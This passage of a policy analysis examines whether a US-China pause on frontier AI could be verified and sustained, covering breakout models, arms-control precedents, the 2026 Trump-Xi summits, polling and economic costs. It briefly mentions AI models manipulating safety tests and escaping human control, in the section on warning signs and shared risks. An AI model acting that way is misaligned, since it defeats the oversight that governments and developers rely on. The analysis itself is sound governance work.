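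The amount of monitoring is also worryingly low. At the start of the pause, the minimum that deters a cheater gives inspectors only a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time. The most that both countries would accept raises that to only 49 percent. In the model, these odds are enough to deter cheating because governments weigh average payoffs and the cheater has a lot to lose. A real government would probably refuse to pause with odds that low. If it insisted on a 90 percent chance of timely discovery, it would need about 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times the amount that either country would accept.

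Gan's main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a cheating leader, which treats compute growth as helping only a cheating follower, though a cheating leader would have more chips too. If the leader needed an amount of progress that had once taken 12 months at full speed to gain a decisive advantage, the follower's time to respond would run out first, and cooperation would end at month 12.4.

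Another assumption, that the leader has lost once the follower passes its frozen level, makes the model look too pessimistic. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach top-expert-dominating AI first, in month 39.6, because the follower would have nobody left to learn from and its own research would be much slower. Being overtaken for a few months is a disaster only if the follower can use its lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centers.

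The payoffs also assume less danger than the scenario itself does. In the simulation, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a compliant 36-month pause. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Six months of safety research lower the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The simulated benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can, a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk from 80 percent to 7 percent; otherwise, the risk falls only from 99 percent to 79 percent.

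The speed of AI progress after the Automated Coder hardly changes the last month in which a pause is supportable. When Gan doubles the time from that milestone to top-expert-dominating AI, from 18 months to 36, the last supportable month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1. The finding that the window shrinks is therefore more robust than any of the dates. It holds whenever compute grows and a cheater can use it.

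### What if the chips stopped growing too?

The two countries could negotiate both conditions. Gan does not report a case in which they also stop adding chips, but it can be calculated from the follower's equation. If they stop on the first day, the follower needs about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause has lasted. If they freeze their stocks after 12 months, the catch-up time settles at about 10.4 months. If they wait 24 months, it settles at 6.6, slightly below the critical window. They would therefore have almost 23 months to arrange a freeze, or about 16 if the leader's growing power to cheat is also counted.

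A freeze from the first day would also make a pause possible at double the baseline cost of monitoring. A pause at that cost requires windows of 13.8 months. By the same reasoning, the follower would take about 15 months to catch up, and a cheating leader would need about 17.

Guarding the chips would help too. In the model, a cheater can use its whole research program in secret. But inspectors stationed at declared data centers would notice at once if a government put those chips back to work, so a secret project would have only hidden chips. If the follower broke out in month 24 with a third of its compute hidden, it would need about 8 months to catch up instead of 5.74. With 1 percent hidden, it would need about 17 months, and probably longer, because the formula leaves out the difficulty of training a frontier model on a small cluster. Counting and guarding chips may gain the two governments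 more time than cheaper monitoring would.

Neither measure stops algorithms from improving. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. In the model, better algorithms would act much like extra compute, so the time left for the pause would start shrinking again. A freeze would also limit how many people could use existing AI, and it would be the largest loss yet for chipmakers. MIRI's draft treaty allows supervised chip production, so it would have to be tightened to impose a freeze.

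### When inspection is the threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but what they see may also help its rival in a war or an arms race. An agreement is possible only if some level of access lets inspectors confirm compliance without helping the rival too much. The problem doesn't arise if a country can check its rival with spies or satellites alone.

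The trade-off explains several agreements and failures. Between the world wars, naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military planes. British officials refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons Britain had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces even though he had stopped his weapons programs by 1996. The Central Intelligence Agency had placed agents among the inspectors and was helping his opponents plan a coup. American officials took this obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

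The INF Treaty on medium-range missiles shows how negotiators can make compliance verifiable without exposing each side's secrets. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The eventual treaty allowed a sensor at the gate of a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

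Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gan on two points. They treat the monitoring budget as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and they think that a fast breakout and a slow response do not by themselves prevent an agreement. If monitoring is perfect and reveals no other secrets, a country learns of cheating immediately and is no worse off than without a deal.

The two accounts agree more than this suggests. In Gan's model, the critical window shrinks toward zero as the cost of monitoring falls, so a pause could last indefinitely if monitoring cost nothing. If that cost represents the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn, rather than money, the model implies that inspections must become more intrusive as the pause goes on. The required rate of discovery doubles in the first two years, so a country that accepted the first year's inspections might refuse the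 ones needed by the third. A larger inspection budget would not reduce this kind of cost. To halve it, engineers would need to invent an equivalent of the missile-plant sensor.

AI is a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's standards, because the same chips can be used to serve customers or train a new model, and much of the work is invisible from outside. But it has one advantage over bombers and missiles, because private companies own most large American data centers and civilian sites generally hold fewer military secrets. The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets would probably be harsher in China, where the government conceals more about the economy and the army.

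### Threatening the other side's project

A country that discovers a breakout could try to stop it instead of restarting its own research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rival states will disable any AI project that threatens their survival, by covert sabotage or, as a last resort, by attacking data centers. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If this worked, a short response window would matter less, because a country that had fallen behind could still damage the leading project.

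The threat of sabotage depends on unusual conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side needs clear limits it can monitor, the ability to sabotage a project and the will to do it. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere, so a company that protected its models properly would weaken the deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Sabotage might support a pause in its early years but could become less effective over time, much as the response window shrinks.

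### When each side would rather stop

All this assumes that breaking out of a pause is tempting. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it shouldn't be, because if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing toward it also risks a war between great powers and a loss of control over the AI. Governments that put survival first would then face a trust dilemma, in which each is willing to stop as long as it believes the other will. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, also finds that catastrophic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

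Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out where one kind of game turns into the other. In their model, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival that takes everything is worth 0, and losing control of superintelligence costs both countries C. A country that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable countries in the least uncertain of their published cases, their formulas give these results:

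| Cost of losing control (C) | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if the other pauses, races if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

A government that regarded human extinction as ten times as bad as victory is good would therefore stop even if its rival continued. The thresholds fall if the winner gains less. The model has only one round and leaves out inspectors and secret cheating, so it can show when governments would want a pause but not how long they would keep to it.

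In both this model and Gan's, a follower that is further behind has less reason to join or keep to a pause. As the leader becomes almost certain to win, the value of C at which the follower will join a pause rises from 1.6 to about 4.2, because a joint pause would leave the follower almost sure to lose. Gan's follower becomes more tempted to cheat as the leader's share of control grows. A large American lead would give the United States more time to respond to a breakout but give China less reason to comply. American negotiators might have to offer China a guaranteed share of the benefits of AI to make a long pause hold.

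Another result common to the models is that a country that fears losing control has less to gain from a breakout. If both governments feared this enough, they would hardly need to threaten each other. A pause would be most fragile between a government that considers a race suicidal and one that does not. The first could not credibly threaten to restart, so the second would have little reason to stay stopped. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief for later work.

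## Would Washington and Beijing agree to one?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold regular talks about it and to warn each other of serious incidents. Nothing they announced would slow a training run in either country, so both governments would have to go much further to reach a pause.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, a Chinese spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Trump was vague about what it might cover. He said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). When a reporter asked which kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that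 we talk about all the time."

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, both governments announced that they would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold the next round of the dialogue by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which match almost word for word except for one term. The White House wrote "super intelligence", a new term that it said both leaders had agreed on (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the phrase doesn't show that officials were discussing AI that outperforms people.

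Trump refused to go further. He said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. The announcement doesn't define an incident or oblige either government to report one, so it requires less than the convention that followed Chernobyl. Rivals have sometimes made a small arrangement shortly before a larger one. The American and Soviet governments agreed on their nuclear hotline on June 20, 1963, and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty 46 days later. But Kennedy had announced the Moscow talks before the hotline existed, so the hotline was probably more a sign of better relations than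 a cause of the treaty.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

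Before the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then talked for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he ranked this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

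The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and wants AI to remain under human control, but the article reports no agreement on military AI. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this declaration was not a formal agreement either.

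Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have tariff cuts to finish and a trade truce that expires on January 10, so they may spend little time on AI.

### What the two governments want

China's government supports AI safety in general terms and opposes restrictions that would keep China behind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control, for testing based on a system's level of risk, and for an international institution under the United Nations. It also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes countries using technological monopolies to cut others off. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

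Xi told Trump at the White House that AI must remain under human control and that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The second remark was probably aimed at American restrictions on chip exports.

In its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), the Trump administration set a goal of global dominance in AI and directed American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Two months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as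 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The action plan calls for government experts to test frontier models for national security risks, so Bessent's offer to exchange testing methods with China fits existing American policy, but a pause would contradict it.

Chinese statements sound more favorable to a pause than American ones, but they are weak evidence that China would accept one. A country that is behind risks little by calling for caution, since a general slowdown would restrain the leader first. Similarly, in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet government proposed banning them. Xi's statements would be stronger evidence if he named a limit that Chinese companies would have to obey.

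### Why agreement looks out of reach

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, makes the pessimistic case in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He considers a conditional slowdown among the few developers at the frontier, which is easier to defend than a permanent freeze on all AI. He argues that even a slowdown requires each government to give up an advantage now while its rival may secretly be keeping one. The American government would not accept a freeze it couldn't check, and the Chinese government would not stop while American companies were ahead. Amir also thinks inspectors cannot examine an AI model as they would a nuclear plant. That is true of small research projects, but frontier training still takes place in large data centers that inspectors can find and count.

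The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, failed before trust became the main problem. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the United States should again refuse any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

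The dispute over chips has since sharpened. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again. The new restrictions also cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a license. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes additional strain from the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy.

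Many Americans who favor talks with China also favor the chip controls. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure (*How Trump should approach AI talks with China*). Amodei wants safety coordination with China while the United States holds "the line on export controls", and he welcomed the incident channel. Combining talks with chip controls can produce agreements that require little of China. It is much less likely to produce a pause, because the Chinese government would have to accept a limit on its companies from a country openly trying to keep them behind.

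Disputes outside AI could interrupt negotiations too. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, which had begun eight months earlier, to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again at both autumn meetings. If a pause took two years to negotiate, the talks would have to survive several such disputes, or the two governments would have to agree to keep AI separate from them.

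Military competition is another obstacle, and the agreement Bessent described would not remove it. A rule that humans must take part in major military decisions restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable the AI may become. Bessent said the rule had nothing to do with competition. He argued in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

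### Why it might still be possible

Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously than they did in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Singer concludes that the governments can now hold the technical conversation that failed in Geneva. He would begin with methods for testing models and for deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Each side would withhold its most sensitive prompts and any specialist knowledge of biology.

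Each country is also exposed to the other's mistakes. Criminals could use either country's models to attack banks in the other, and neither government can prevent this alone. But cyberattacks can also worsen relations between governments, as Bessent's complaint about Chinese models shows. The risk of a model escaping human control is a stronger reason to cooperate, because neither government would gain if that happened. The Chinese and American leaders both say that humans must stay in control, although Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

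Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks Washington and Beijing can reach an agreement without trusting each other. Before moving to AI policy, she chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she advises negotiators to agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in AI development would slow or stop when those signs appeared, rather than seek a permanent speed limit.

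The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more skillful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or a sudden jump in a company's use of chips. Development would stop before anyone reached the dangerous capability. Wagman accepts that verification can never be perfect. Cheating only has to be likely enough to be discovered, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice.

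This plan is attractive because governments could sign it while still disagreeing about how near the danger is. A government that expected no danger would think it was giving up little. Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated way to slow down or stop works on the same principle.

The leading country would reach the warning signs before the other. Suppose the two governments had agreed to stop once AI doubled a company's pace of research. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic had reached about that point in October 2026. A Chinese company seven months behind would reach it in May 2027. If each country stopped only when its own companies reached that point, the United States would stop first and lose its lead. If both stopped as soon as any company in either country reached it, Chinese companies would have to stop while they were still behind. Negotiators could probably find a compromise,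 but they would again be bargaining over relative power, which the plan was meant to avoid.

Measuring the signs would also be hard. METR needed access to Anthropic's staff and internal data to make its estimate. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies encourages outside evaluators like METR, but American evaluators alone would not satisfy the Chinese government. Each side would need a way to check the other's findings without reading its research.

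Scholars who are hopeful about the dialogue mostly expect slow progress. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Brookings describes a continuing exchange of methods that might lead to informal understandings, and says this exchange should not be a negotiation. This approach may suit testing new models, but it would probably take too long to produce a pause by 2028.

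Forecasters have made few estimates of how likely an agreement is. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 5 to 20 percent chance to something like Plan A, which starts with a deal between the two countries. That estimate predates both the incident channel and the project's November forecasts, which implied less time to reach a deal. A plain pause would require less of governments than Plan A, so it might be somewhat more likely.

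### How the American lead cuts both ways

Finke puts the American lead in AI models at around seven months. If the United States halted alone, Chinese companies that relied entirely on their own research would catch up in about that time. If four fifths of their progress had been coming from American work, they could keep learning from existing American research, but this would help less as the gap closed. By Gan's simplified formula, they would then catch up in about 14 months, twice the original lead. The United States could therefore stop alone for half a year and probably still be ahead, but not for two years.

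The same lead gives China a reason to refuse a freeze, because a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent. China has long resisted formal talks on nuclear weapons for a similar reason, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. At the Shenzhen summit, the three presidents declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and accepted no limits.

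But China's nuclear gap is much wider than its gap in AI. At the start of 2025 it had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000. A country seven months behind in AI gives up less by stopping and has more to fear if the leader continues.

When progress speeds up, each month of the lead represents more progress. If American companies now advance twice as fast as before, they make as much progress in seven months as they used to make in 14. If Chinese companies don't speed up in the same way, a freeze in 2028 would leave them much further behind than one in 2027. The Chinese government might then be less willing to accept the later freeze, although American leaders might feel safer offering it.

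How the halt works decides who loses by it:

| Terms | Position of Chinese models during the pause | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop on the same day | About seven months behind | China would be locked in second place |
| Both stop at the same level of capability | Equal, once they catch up | The United States would lose its lead |
| Both stop on the same day, and China gets something in return | Behind, with compensation | American officials would have to help a rival |

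The third arrangement has the best precedent. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 in return for the freeze on fortifying Pacific bases. China's compensation might be access to American models for ordinary use, a guaranteed share of the income from AI, or more chips.

Singer's objection to trading chips for safety is strongest while the race continues, since China could use the chips to catch up. Under a pause, inspectors could verify that companies used the chips in declared data centers only to serve customers. The United States would then risk less by selling them, though every extra chip would speed up a breakout if the pause collapsed.

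Access to American chips may also be worth less to Beijing than it was in 2024. Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds up its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is "probably many years behind", but he has an interest in saying so. Within a year of an earlier round of American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips for a Huawei phone that the controls were meant to block, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

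If Bessent is right, the lead in models determines who is ahead when a pause begins, while the supply of chips determines how quickly China could advance if it later broke the pause. An American president might accept a smaller lead in models if China's shortage of chips gave the United States more time to respond to cheating.

### What other countries can do

The countries that supply the chip industry have the most power to help or obstruct a pause. Taiwan manufactures the most advanced processors, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, South Korea produces most of the fast memory they need, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. If these governments withheld chips and machinery from countries outside an agreement, a newcomer would struggle to build a frontier data center.

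Japan and the Netherlands can act fairly quickly when the United States presses them. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. But those rules protected an American advantage. Under a pause, Asian and European suppliers would give up sales to their largest customers, most of them American, and would probably ask for compensation.

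Taiwan's role would raise a diplomatic problem, because China would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. But inspections can take place there without such recognition. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under an older arrangement involving the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. Inspectors could visit Taiwanese chip factories on similar terms.

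The European Union can influence AI companies that sell in its market. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling MIRI proposes, and the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a dangerous model from sale in Europe. European regulators could demand evidence from anyone selling a model that an agreement prohibited, but they could not stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training one for use elsewhere.

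Britain has less power over the industry but useful experience. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. In November 2023, its government brought American and Chinese officials together at Bletchley Park, where both countries signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. British experts could help design tests that both sides accept, although the Chinese government may doubt that a close American ally would be impartial.

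Amir thinks middle powers such as Australia could draft rules that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to propose first. He recommends crisis hotlines and limits that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal force. He hopes that keeping these rules would gradually build trust. That would probably help a pause only a little, because a government that keeps a promise in its own interest gives little evidence that it would keep one that required a sacrifice.

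In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on its governance. The panel could give governments a shared account of the risks, which matters because the public in China and the United States would distrust an assessment made by the other country. China prefers to work through the UN, but the Trump administration rejects UN control of AI. Negotiating a pause there would also involve nearly 200 governments, although the problem mainly concerns the United States and China.

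### Two countries first, others later

The test ban shows how an agreement between rivals can spread. The three governments that negotiated the 1963 treaty opened it to all countries, and more than 120 others eventually joined. China and France, the countries most determined to catch up, refused. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

An AI agreement could follow the same sequence with better prospects, because nearly all the frontier companies are in the United States and China, which would be its first two members. The two could begin with matching national orders and inspections of each other's largest data centers, then invite the chip-supplying countries to help write the export rules. Other governments would join once the two had shown that the inspections worked.

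MIRI expects that a third party would need a couple of years to catch up, so Washington and Beijing would have to widen the agreement within that time. If a two-country pause began at the end of 2028, they would have until about the end of 2030 to bring in other countries or cut off those countries' supply of chips. They could cut off the chips without waiting for a worldwide treaty.

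## Could a pause survive American domestic politics?

Most Americans say they would support a pause on advanced AI, but hardly any choose a candidate on that basis, so a president can refuse a pause without losing many votes. A president who agreed to one would have to defend it against investors and could not be sure that the next president would keep it.

### Stop or slow down?

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68 percent of likely voters supported the proposal, including 63 percent of Republicans, according to Common Dreams. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reported nearly the same level of support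 for a temporary pause.

Support looks much weaker in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options for the pace of development instead of a single proposal. Fewer than a third of adults wanted companies to stop.

| Pollster | Date | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July 30–August 4, 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
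| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults | Choice of four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The gap between 68 and 30 percent probably comes mostly from the choices on offer. People who think AI is moving too fast will support a pause if the alternative is no pause, but many of them choose a slowdown when that is an option. Other polls also suggest that the public prefers a slowdown to a pause, though most people would accept a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, a majority of likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules at all, according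 to AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found just under two thirds in favor of an immediate one, but nearly three quarters in favor of slow, heavily regulated development.

Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a pause, but didn't mention its downsides or China. In a December 2025 survey that did mention China, 8 in 10 registered voters still preferred careful development to rapid advancement (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). But careful development is much easier to support than a pause, so the result is little guide to how a pause would fare once opponents started saying that China would win.

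Opinion has been fairly steady, at least over the past year. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). By late September, after a summer of alarming incidents and public warnings from AI researchers, the figure was 64 percent, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55 percent, but was 53 percent in September. The warnings seem to have made AI more prominent without changing many minds.

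### What decides a vote

When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people after the midterms what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Polls that let people name or rate several issues give much higher figures. In October, 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In a Gallup survey that month, 30 percent of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote. In exit polls, data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). For a politician deciding whether to ignore AI,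 the 1 percent is probably the better guide, because people who care about AI but care more about grocery prices will usually vote on grocery prices.

Openly supporting the industry is politically riskier. Before the election, 61 percent of registered voters said they disliked officials who support data centers in their area, and only 8 percent said they liked them (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Even among Republican voters, 44 percent disliked such officials and 14 percent liked them.

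Neither party has a clear advantage with the public on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trust the Republicans more and 39 percent trust neither. This would help a pause treaty, which would need votes from both parties in the Senate. It also means neither party yet has an obvious reason to devote scarce time in Congress to a pause, when its voters mainly want lower prices.

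### The vote on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters opposed data-center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to it and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Places that voted for restrictions differed little by party, according to Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, whom Mills quotes.

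Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It is hard to tell how much those positions contributed, because Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost in Texas, had also grown more skeptical of data centers as the vote approached, and President Trump's approval rating was near a record low.

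Most of the objections had little to do with superintelligence. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and participants in Cygnal's focus groups described "soulless" buildings where nobody works. A company could answer many of these complaints by paying for its own power plants or building somewhere else. The ballots also came from communities where data centers were already in dispute. Across the country, the *National Pre-election Study* (2026) found that 52 percent of likely voters thought new data centers were bad for the nation and 26 percent thought they were good. By contrast, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten adults opposed having one in their own area.

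A moratorium on data centers therefore has a larger and more motivated constituency than a pause, but it would do less to slow frontier AI development. The two causes could still help each other. Local campaigners have shown that they can win votes against a rich industry, and supporters of a pause need voters who will punish politicians for ignoring them.

### Money and the Senate

The industry's main campaign network, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its supporters include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, and its groups helped candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. According to the newsletter Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly in the election and the safety groups did well. That should make legislators less afraid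 of voting for regulation.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's September call for slower development. But that call was only for a slower pace. A bill to stop frontier training would probably unite AI companies in opposition, even though they disagree about lesser measures.

Congress has not yet passed even measures weaker than a pause. On September 29, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews, the same day six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Quinnipiac had just found that 86 percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9 percent opposed it. If opponents could stop something so popular, polls showing 68 percent support for a pause are a poor guide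 to its chances.

The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation, but Democratic majorities cannot pass a pause alone. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump opposes a slowdown because it might give China an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

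Trump could change course on AI without angering most of his voters. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety over innovation as their main priority for AI. Only 40 percent of them approved of Trump's AI policy, though his presidency as a whole had a net approval of 53 points among them. A Republican president who proposed a pause would be harder to accuse of weakness toward China and would win over some Republican senators.

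### What it would cost to stop

American growth has come to depend heavily on AI investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. He warned against concluding that growth would have been almost zero without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other businesses would have invested more.

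Spending has increased since. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, or about 2 percent of US output. If a pause halved this spending and nothing replaced it, demand would fall by up to 1 percent of output. The loss at home would be smaller, because some of the money goes abroad and many of the chips and servers are imported. A drop of that size could turn slow growth into a recession, but it would not by itself be a depression.

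Falling share prices could do more damage than canceled construction. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT came out. The following month Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, calculated that a crash as large as the one after the dot-com boom would cost American households more than $20 trillion. She estimated that the resulting cuts in consumer spending would reduce growth by about two percentage points.

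Frontier developers are especially exposed to a pause because investors are paying for models that do not exist yet. In September 2026, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both companies could keep selling existing models, and at first they might earn more by spending less on training. But competitors would gradually match those models and push down their prices, and investors would mark down the shares long before then.

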